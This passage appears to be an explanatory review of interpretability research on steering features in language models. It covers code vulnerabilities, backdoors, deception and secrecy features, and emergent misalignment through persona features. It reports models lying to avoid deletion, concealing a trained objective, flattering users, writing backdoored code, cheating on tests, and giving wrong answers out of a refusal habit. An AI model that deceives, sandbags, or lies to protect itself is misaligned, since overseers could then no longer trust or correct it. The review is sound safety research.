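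The explanation suggests that steering changed which operation the model attributed to the function, rather than only making the token "3" more likely. This evidence would be stronger if the explanation had come before the answer, because a model that has already written "3" may describe the function as a sum to match it.

### Unsafe code

Feature 1M/570621, which the team found with a classifier, is active on security vulnerabilities in code and on pictures of people getting past security measures. When the team clamped it to 5 times its maximum and had the model write a short C program that copies a string, the program reserved one byte too few for the copy. This causes a buffer overflow, a common vulnerability in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The program also didn't release its memory. The unsteered model made neither mistake.

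A related feature from the 34M dictionary responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Clamping it made the model write a program with a backdoor and label it as one in the variable names. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much about danger from such features, since models were already known to be able to write unsafe code. They add that their study does not show that any of the features is useful for safety.

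Like the Golden Gate Bridge results, these are all single examples without success rates. The study also does not report what happens when an unrelated feature is clamped to the same strength.

### How many errors does steering fix?

Later studies do report rates, but for open-weight models that are probably much smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They also define errors more strictly. A program counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests, so code that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer counts as an error.

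Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and ready-made SAEs for all 26 of its layers. The model tried to solve about 1,000 simple Python problems, each with three tests, and solved 29.9%. Tahimic and Cheng recorded feature activations on the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. They used half of the problems to select the features that differed most between problems the model went on to solve and those it failed, and 40% of the problems for the main analysis.

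To steer towards correct code, the researchers chose the feature whose activity was most exclusive to problems the model went on to solve. Even this feature's activation rate was only 22 percentage points higher on solved problems than on unsolved ones. They added its direction to the residual stream at the strength that fixed the most errors. Steering fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. On 1,000 problems, these rates would fix about 28 programs and break 44, so the model would do slightly worse overall. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, steering with the same feature fixed 2.93% of incorrect programs.

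The feature could be right despite the low repair rate. A small model fails many problems because it lacks the ability to solve them, and steering along a single direction won't supply the missing algorithm. Steering is more likely to help when the model already has the ability. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) started from programs in which a one-billion-parameter model had predicted variable types correctly, then edited the programs, for example by renaming types, until the predictions were wrong. Steering could then restore correct predictions.

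Other results make the label "correct code" doubtful. When Tahimic and Cheng altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write along this direction, 83.6% of the previously correct programs broke, compared with 19.0% when they did the same for an unrelated feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. But the altered model often produced only comments or nothing, and the tokens that the direction promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment marks. Removing a direction that helps the model start writing code would also break these programs, even if that direction had nothing to do with correctness.

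The attempt to steer towards incorrect code failed more plainly. The chosen feature made the model repeat the digit 8.

### An alarm for wrong programs

Tahimic and Cheng also chose features to predict incorrect and correct code, and reported that the feature for incorrect code was a much better predictor. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases it identifies), was 0.821, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. The feature for correct code scored 0.504. They concluded that the model has detectors for anomalies but nothing comparable for valid code.

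The figures don't support this conclusion well. About 70% of the programs were wrong, so labelling every program wrong would give a precision of about 0.70 and an F1 score of about 0.82, the same as the feature. Labelling every program correct would give an F1 score of about 0.46, a little below the feature for correct code. The asymmetry disappears with a measure that doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs. Given a random failure and a random success, either feature ranks them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

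This also weakens their proposal to protect correct programs by steering only when the alarm goes off. At the reported precision and recall, the alarm would go off for nearly all correct programs too.

The feature is read before the model writes anything, so it can't be detecting errors in the model's code. It may track how hard the problem looks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe at the same point, the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the first attempt would pass. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance. The probe's signal remained after a control for length, but length is only one of the things that make a problem hard.

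### Choosing the correct program out of four

In a different experiment, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave finished programs to four open-weight models of 7–8 billion parameters and tested whether the models' activations distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. They compared activations on correct and incorrect solutions to the same task, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They then tested whether they could use this direction to pick the correct program out of four.

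Using the code error feature to pick a program succeeded on 50–56% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming problems, and on 41–61% of tasks from HumanEval, an easier set. This was better than using the models' stated confidence and far better than picking the program the model rated most probable, which was the correct one only 5–6% of the time on BigCodeBench.

That last figure is suspiciously low, because random choice would give 25%. The likely explanation is that the correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models wrote the three wrong ones, and models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written code. But then a direction could also score well by distinguishing reference solutions from machine-written ones, without detecting errors.

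Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such differences. They paired each reference solution with a copy that differed only by one small fault, such as a plus changed to a minus, and kept only the pairs whose faulty copy failed the tests. They made a difference-of-means vector from these pairs and tested it on new pairs of the same kind, then on the original choice of four.

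| Benchmark | New single-fault pairs | Choice of four, vector from single-fault pairs | Choice of four, vector from the original programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, a vector that detects introduced faults well does worse than guessing when used to choose among independently written programs. Part of the drop comes from the choice of layer, since selecting it with BigCodeBench's own tasks raises the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program and judging independent attempts are different properties.

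The difference between reference and machine-written code may not explain the original 56.7%. In a variant of the experiment, another language model rewrote some of the faulty programs, which should have brought that difference back, but the score on the choice of four hardly changed (19.0%). It therefore remains unclear what the more successful vector detects.

The results also depend on how the activations are read. For vectors made and tested with plain prompts, averaging over the whole program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token gave 48–54%. Reading only the last token did better on HumanEval. No single set-up was best on both benchmarks, which makes it hard to claim that a model has a single correctness direction.

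The way features interact may also indicate whether code is correct. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) graphed how transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B contributed to one another for each line of code the model wrote. They then trained a classifier on properties of the graphs, such as how densely their parts were connected. In Python, Java and C++, the classifier predicted whether a line was correct better than the simpler measures they tried, and changing selected features repaired some faulty code. GPT-4o labelled the lines as correct or incorrect, so the classifier was trained to predict another model's judgement rather than test results.

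### Steering away from vulnerabilities

In a later study of unsafe code, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors from secure and insecure programs and measured activations along them while models wrote code. The activations often indicated a flaw as the model was writing it. They describe the models as "aware" of the vulnerabilities. A more cautious description is that the activations distinguish flawed code from sound code, but this does not stop the model from producing the flaw.

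Steering might put that information to use. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, covering five kinds of flaw. They steered the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Steering for safety alone often made the code less likely to work, so they added a second vector, made by subtracting safe programs that don't work from safe programs that do. The table gives the percentage of programs that were vulnerable, then the percentage that were correct.

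| Flaw | Unsteered | Safety vector | Safety and correctness vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Improper certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

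The improvement is large for unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns untrusted data back into objects. For path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, steering with two vectors still leaves the model with less working code and almost as many vulnerabilities. Each row covers only 51 to 70 questions, and Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths on those same questions, so the figures show the method's best case. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still improved the balance of safety and correctness for four of the five flaws.

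Their search for the right heads is also relevant to the code error feature. They ranked heads by how well a probe on each could tell safe code from vulnerable code, then switched off the top 256 one at a time to measure how much the model's preference for safe code changed. The size of this change had almost no correlation with the probe ranking. For each flaw, the head with the largest effect ranked 64th or lower in the probe ranking, so how well a head detected a flaw did not indicate whether steering would work there.

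## Features for deception, secrecy and honesty

Researchers can test whether a program works by running it, but testing for a lie is harder because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. When introducing their deception features, Templeton and colleagues cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model needs the concept of a lie to predict the dialogue in a spy novel, and it can write a convincing lie for a character when a user asks for one, but neither means that it is lying to the user it is talking to.

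A feature's label is mostly evidence that the model represents a concept. The feature labelled "treacherous turns" activates, for example, on text about a company that pulls a bait-and-switch just after completing a takeover. The secrecy feature activates on film dialogue about black ops and a comment about donating under a pseudonym, among other texts. To work as a lie detector, a feature would also have to be active when the model's own answer contradicts information it has, and inactive when the model merely writes about deceit.

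### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Steering with the secrecy feature, 1M/268551, can make Claude 3 Sonnet lie. When researchers clamped the feature to 5 times its maximum and let the model reason in a scratchpad before replying, it wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. So a feature that responds to other people's secrets in text can also change how the model behaves. The experiment doesn't show whether the feature is active when the model says something untrue without steering.

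In a second experiment, the model produced an untruth on its own. The team asked it to "forget" a word, and it claimed to have done so. A transformer can't do this, because the word stays in the context, where later tokens can still attend to it. Among the features active just before the reply, the team found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095). When they clamped it to 2 times its maximum at that point, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced an accurate answer.

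This is the study's best evidence about deception, because the conflict feature was active during the false claim, before anyone steered it. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted such a feature in advance, and a search for "deception" could easily have missed it. But there are more ordinary explanations. The model may have taken "forget" as a request to stop mentioning the word, which would make its reply closer to politeness than to a lie. And a feature for dilemmas, pushed above its normal range, might make the model write about whatever dilemma is at hand, which here is most obviously that it can't do what the user asked.

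Flattery can also lead to false statements. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unsteered model replied that the saying dated back to at least the 1800s. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model accepted the claim and called the user "an unmatched genius". The model evidently had the information to correct the user, but the feature that changed its answer responds to fawning praise, such as that of courtiers addressing the emperor Nero, and has no particular connection with lying.

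Each of these results is a single example. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised that such features exist, since the model's training data must have included many stories of betrayal and sycophancy. They were more interested in when the features become active. They also worried that the dictionary might divide up ideas about dishonesty in a misleading way, or that a feature's effects might not match the texts that activate it, though they had not seen evidence of either problem.

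### Holding an answer and withholding it

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a case in which a model represents the right answer but gives the wrong one. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

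The model had not lost track of the facts. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The researchers traced the errors to a different feature, which is normally active when the model notices harm in a request and offers something else instead. They called it "refuse and redirect". When they suppressed it, accuracy rose to 93%. (The two figures of 93% measure different things.)

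So a model can represent an answer internally but fail to give it, and researchers can sometimes detect that answer in its activations. In this setting, a monitor that compared the "correct answer" feature with the model's choice could catch most of the errors without a feature for deception.

It is less clear that the model is deceiving anyone. Its score of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, whereas a model that always chose the wrong answer on purpose would score close to zero. This fits the mechanism the researchers found, in which the parts of the model that normally pick out the right option gave both options similar attention, often with slightly more on the wrong one. The behaviour looks like a refusal habit in a format that doesn't allow refusals. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements.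 The researchers asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

### Do deception features respond to lies?

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested deception features on open-weight models. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which it is easy to tell whether the model's statement is false. The prompt tells the model that it is secretly the Fascist leader, supplies an invented record of earlier rounds, and has the other players demand to know which side it is on. If the model tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10.

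DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 using an existing dictionary of features labelled by a language model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. It may have been responding to the game's rules, which describe hidden roles and secret loyalties whether or not the player lies. Using it as a lie detector would first require checking that it stays inactive when a player in the same game tells the truth.

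The feature labels may be at fault, rather than the SAE dictionary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes to detect several kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B, using either raw activations or SAE features. On most datasets, the probes on SAE features did about as well as those on raw activations, or slightly worse. The dictionary therefore keeps most of the information that separates lies from honest answers, even if no single label identifies it.

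DeLeeuw and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a second experiment, but the evidence there is weaker. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. Even without feature labels, SAE activations separated the cases in which it traded from those in which it refused. But making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The features that separated the cases best also included ones labeled "quantity fields in structured data" and "securities market regulation", which suggests that the separation partly reflects the format and subject of the text.

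*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on LessWrong, compared answers from a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hide an objective. To find features, it compared 3,573 answers that concealed the objective with 3,573 that confessed it. Forty-three features were significantly more active on the concealing answers. Of the two that the post examined closely, one responded to stock phrases in which an AI describes itself as a helpful assistant, and the other to answers that praise the question and then drift away from it. Both features track how evasive answers are worded, so they might miss an evasion that used different words, and they would probably also be active on many harmless replies. For the second feature, half of the difference also appeared in the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained to hide an objective.

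*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that a model's activations before a decision help predict whether it will act deceptively. The paper defines deception by what the model did, so it presents the signal as a predictor of behaviour, not as direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

### Can steering stop a lie?

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying in Llama 3.3 70B, using features and steering tools from the interpretability company Goodfire. In this version of the game the two sides were Snails and Slugs, and the model secretly led the Slugs. The team tried more than 100 features with labels related to deception, and none prevented the lie, even at the minimum setting. With the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" turned fully down or fully up, the model still claimed to be a Snail.

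The tools worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas. But that is a much easier task than stopping lies, because the model only has to leave out certain words. To stop lying, it has to give up its best chance of winning a game that the prompt told it to play "ruthlessly to win". The study gives no success rates for individual features. It also checked which features were active in Gemma but steered Llama, so we don't know whether the features that failed in Llama were active when it lied.

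Steering can reduce lying in games. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent has information that the others need to avoid a deadly room. The researchers tested four strengths of honesty steering with 49 runs each, and even the weakest changed the model slightly. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the agent deceived the others in 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% of runs, while the share in which it was honest rose from 6% to 92%. Honesty left the agent worse off, as it ended up alone in a room with food in 27% of runs at the strongest setting, compared with 76% at the weakest.

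Steering too strongly can lower the rate of honest behaviour. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, the model was honest in half of the test cases without steering, and the honest rate peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonest behaviour fell further, but more runs ended in invalid outcomes.

#### Deception vectors in a reasoning model

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to look for deceit. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) gave one such model, QwQ-32b, a fact and told it that it would be deleted if it told the truth and kept running if it lied. The model lied about at least 60% of the facts in every category. The researchers then subtracted its activations on the same questions without the threat from its activations with the threat. They call the direction along which these differences varied most a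 deception vector.

The vector detected deception with 89% accuracy. But the test compared prompts that contained the threat with prompts that said only that the model could choose to lie or be honest, and the unsteered model never lied in response to the second kind. A vector that detected the threat rather than deception could therefore also have scored well.

Steering provides a better test because the prompt no longer contains the threat. When Wang and colleagues added the vector under the prompt that let the model choose whether to lie, the rate of lying rose from 0 to 40%, and another 8% of answers broke the required format. They summarize this as the model lying without explicit prompts, which slightly overstates the result, since the prompt did mention lying. In their example, the model writes that the user may want it to lie, then concludes that it must. The vector may have made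 the model more likely to treat the option of lying as an instruction. In some cases the model lied even though its written reasoning had settled on the honest answer, so reading the reasoning would not have been enough to predict the lie.

In a second experiment, the model played characters with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband. Another model scored each reply for lying, on a scale starting at 0 for honest. The average was 0.70 without steering. Steering towards honesty lowered it to 0.59, and steering away from honesty raised it to 0.83. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt to be honest lowered the average to 0.53, more than the steering vector did.

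#### Choosing features because they work

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, report much stronger control over Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In their prompts, they gave the model a random string, told it that the string needed to stay hidden, and had a user ask for it. They counted any reply that did not reveal the string as deceptive, which would include an open refusal to share it.

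To find features, they started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and traced which transcoder features led from there to the output. They steered the features that seemed related to secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept the 112 that flipped the model's answer. They then steered the ten that appeared in the most prompts together. Subtracting 5 times each feature's activation made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously hidden it. Adding the same amount made it hide the string in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it.

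The selection of features makes these results hard to interpret. Suppose any large push to the activations flips the answer one time in ten, whatever the feature means. A researcher who tries 1,000 pushes and keeps the successful ones will have a list of about 100, and these will probably work again on the same prompts. Lim and colleagues started from features with relevant labels, so their list is less arbitrary. But they chose the top ten and tested them on the same 100 prompts. A test on new prompts, with features chosen in advance, would be much more convincing.

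The team compared the top ten features with control groups, and the top ten had a significantly larger effect. But the controls came from the same list of 112 features, so the comparison shows that some features on the list are stronger than others, not how often an unrelated feature would flip the answer. The comparison also favours common features, because multiplicative steering has no effect on prompts where a feature is inactive, and the team had picked the top ten for being active on the most prompts. Some features also appear on the list more than once under different labels, so a control group could contain one of the top ten.

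Two features stood out in a fairer comparison within the top ten, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Suppressing this pair made the model reveal 100% of the hidden strings, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs of the other eight.

Turning the top ten features *up* also made the model reveal the string in half of the cases where it had hidden it, which counts against the label "deception features". If the features represented an intention to hide something, this should not happen. Part of the effect may come from disrupting the model's ability to follow the instruction, which steering in either direction could do. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of a deception feature and that their selection may be biased. They also tried only one steering strength.

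### Why the results differ

These studies all use the word "deception", but they tested different behaviours and chose their directions in different ways.

| Study | Behaviour | How they chose the direction | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claiming to have forgotten a word | Active just before the reply | Model reveals the word |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lying about a secret role in a game | Label | No effect on the lie |
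| Wang and colleagues | Giving a false answer to a factual question | Difference between prompts with and without a threat | Lying rises from 0 to 40% |
| Lim and colleagues | Keeping a string hidden, as instructed | Relevant label, then success at flipping the answer | Model reveals every hidden string |

How the features were chosen probably explains much of the difference between the last row and DeLeeuw and colleagues' result. Lim and colleagues kept only features that had already changed the behaviour, while DeLeeuw and colleagues kept whatever a label search returned. A label can fail to predict a feature's effects for many reasons unrelated to deception. Still, features for secrecy did better than features for deception across these studies. The feature that produced a lie in Claude and the one that stayed active in Gemma were both for secrecy, and only two labels on Lim and colleagues'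 list mention deception. This may be partly because the prompts mention secrets.

The false statements in these tasks can also have different causes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and fail to admit it. Its false report looks like deceit, even though a coin toss produced it rather than any aim to mislead. Real models can produce false statements for reasons unrelated to their effect on the listener, and a direction that controls one of these causes need not control the others.

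Shkolnikov suggests comparing a falsehood that benefits the model, such as denying an illegal trade it made, with one that does not, such as confessing to a trade it did not make. If the model favours the false answer only when doing so benefits it, the benefit is probably part of the cause. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism it seemed to imply. In other cases, changing what the listener knew changed how much the model favoured a misleading answer.

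Even when a model deceives, the aim may come from the prompt. A model that lies after being told to win at all costs is playing the role it was assigned. A model that hides a string because it was instructed to is even further from one that deceives its user for its own purposes. Fine-tuning can also lead to deception by giving a model a persona that includes deceit.

Differences between models could also matter. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupts an answer that steering has pushed off topic and returns to the user's request. Smaller models rarely do this. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, the request was to win, so the same tendency could have brought the model back to lying. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another study steered deception features in the same model and changed its answers greatly.

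### Claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven commercial models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into the process, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66–100% of trials. After control prompts, such as writing a history of Rome or generating ideas about consciousness, six of the seven did so in at most 2% of trials. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which claimed experience in every trial even without a preceding prompt.

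To test whether the claims were role-play, Berg and colleagues steered six Goodfire features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels about deception or role-play. After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. They ran 50 trials per condition, steering two to four of the features together in each trial. The model said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them. With the features suppressed, it gave short answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now." With them amplified, it wrote that it was a program without awareness.

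Berg and colleagues argue that role-play would produce the opposite result. If the model claimed experience to please the user, amplifying role-play should produce more claims. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be role-playing when it *denies* having experience. They do not conclude that the model is conscious; it could sincerely represent itself as having experiences and be wrong.

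They support this reading with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, which suggests that the features affect honesty in general. But without the unsteered model's score, we can't tell whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. A false answer also isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have learned the misconception as fact.

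A competing explanation is that companies train models to deny being conscious, and suppressing these features weakens that trained denial. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering produced no claims of experience after the control prompts and did not make the model more willing to write violent or sexual content. This is good evidence that the steering doesn't weaken the model's training in general. It doesn't rule out a specific effect on denials of consciousness, which might appear only when the self-focus prompt has already brought the model close to claiming experience.

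The model may also be continuing the kind of text it has just written. The self-focus prompt leads to pages of present-tense description of awareness, and "Yes. I am here. Now." fits that style. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of inner life without representing this as role-play, in which case turning down role-play features would not stop the imitation.

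All of these readings assume that the feature labels are roughly right, which there is reason to doubt. One of the six features is labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues turned a feature with this label fully down and fully up in the same model, and neither setting stopped an obvious lie. If the feature does not control lying when the model has the correct answer, its effect on claims of experience is weak evidence that those claims are honest. Berg and colleagues do not report a test with unrelated features at the same strength, so many other features might also change the answer. Steering the same six features, and random ones for comparison, on questions where the model demonstrably has the answer would help to decide between these explanations.

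## Personas, emotions and test awareness in later production models

Templeton and colleagues linked one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to the model's own role as an assistant. When they clamped it to −2 times its maximum activation, the model stopped acting as an assistant and called itself a person. This was again a single example. It also has a mundane explanation, which is that without the signal that one speaker is an AI, a chat is most likely to continue as one person talking to another. Later studies count how often steering changes a model's behavior, and the better ones also steer with an unrelated direction as a control.

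Most of them add a direction instead of clamping it, and they give the strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is a twentieth of that length.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Persona features became important in 2025 because they offered an explanation for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, to write insecure code by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. It then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect after training on bad advice in eight other domains. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with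 robbing a bank.

To find out what the training had changed, the OpenAI team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 open-ended prompts through GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it, and took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

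The limit on incoherence matters because a judge can misclassify incoherent text as malicious. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, incoherence and apparent misalignment rose together, even when that text was harmless. With a stricter incoherence limit of 5%, apparent misalignment fell below 1%.

The strongest of the ten features is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in fan fiction, and the team labelled it "toxic persona". It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. When one jailbreak of this kind was compared with one harmless prompt, the feature was more active on the jailbreak about 96% of the time. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction.

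Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this removed the misalignment almost completely from the version trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

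As a control, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on *correct* advice in the same domains. These versions did not become misaligned, and the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated them from the misaligned ones, so the feature does not simply respond to fine-tuning or to the subject of the advice. The team chose the ten features for their success at steering, a weakness shared with Lim and colleagues' study of deception. But they chose them for causing misalignment in the original model, and steering with them also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. A feature that merely disrupted the original model would probably not have done this.

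The study also suggests why training on bad advice makes the toxic persona feature more active. Training makes the example answers more probable, and steering GPT-4o with the feature had the same effect for every dataset of incorrect advice. For almost all datasets of correct advice, steering made the answers less probable. Amplifying a character the model already represents is therefore an easy way to fit the bad examples, but it also brings out the character's other behavior.

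The feature might give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model's misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Another experiment gives some support to deception labels, which did badly in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game. After the team trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, the model became more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have. Of the candidate features they steered, one that is active on conversations in which one character lies to another had the second-largest effect on this behaviour. Here too, the team chose the feature by its effect.

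### Turning the assistant back up

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation had fallen in the misaligned models. The feature that fell most is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant message, so OpenAI called it the "assistant persona". When it was turned up at a strength of 0.4, fewer than 1% of each misaligned model's answers were misaligned and fewer than 1% were incoherent.

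In the reverse experiment, many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when turned down. This fits the result in Claude 3 Sonnet, where suppressing the assistant feature made the model act like an ordinary person. Removing the default role apparently doesn't make a model malicious.

It is less certain that the assistant's role is what restores good behaviour. The ten most effective features include one for grief-filled notices and another for legal and financial jargon. These texts resemble a typical chatbot answer mainly in their sober tone, so the features may work partly by changing the model's register. The assistant feature was the only one that worked without making the model less coherent, which is some evidence that it does more than change the register.

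### Personas in open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models and added a comparison with random features. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a control version on good advice from the same domain. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers at least 16.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the controls.

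The researchers chose 126 features with suitable labels, such as manipulation or sarcasm, from those that differed most between the two versions. They steered the well-behaved models with each of these and with 50 random features per model from the same pool. A result counted only if at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The table gives percentages of misaligned answers, with averages calculated at each feature's best steering strength.

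| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Strongest feature | Average, chosen features | Average, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0 | 62.1 (harmful jailbreak persona) | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5 | 35.0 (prescriptive gender morality) | 4.63 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1 | 24.6 (propagandistic praise) | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7 | 16.3 (Machiavellian strategist) | 3.28 | 0.20 |

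This control shows that steering strongly along a feature amplified by fine-tuning is not enough to make a model malicious. The two groups of features came from the same pool and differed mainly in their labels. But only 25 of the 126 chosen features worked, so a feature with a relevant label is much more likely to work but will probably still fail. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning did not predict its effect. The comparison also lacks figures for Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking result.

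Restoring suppressed features also reduced misaligned answers here. In the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice, turning up a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, turning up a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut them from 27.5% to 1.3%.

#### Where the personas come from

If fine-tuning amplifies personas that a model already has, those personas presumably come from pretraining. The companies have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from an open collection for those that most activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blog posts. The sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone across many subjects.

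Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents, so the content of the documents matters as well as the format.

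None of this proves that such documents created the features, because a feature for villains would be active on stories about villains wherever it came from. Testing that would require adding or removing the documents before pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides better evidence on a narrower question. It extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions. Extracting the directions first counters the objection that a persona direction merely describes a model that has already become misaligned.

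### Answering or declining

Some features affect whether the assistant answers a question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can name Michael Jordan's sport, but it declines to name one for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. The researchers traced how features affected one another and found that declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model claimed that he plays chess.

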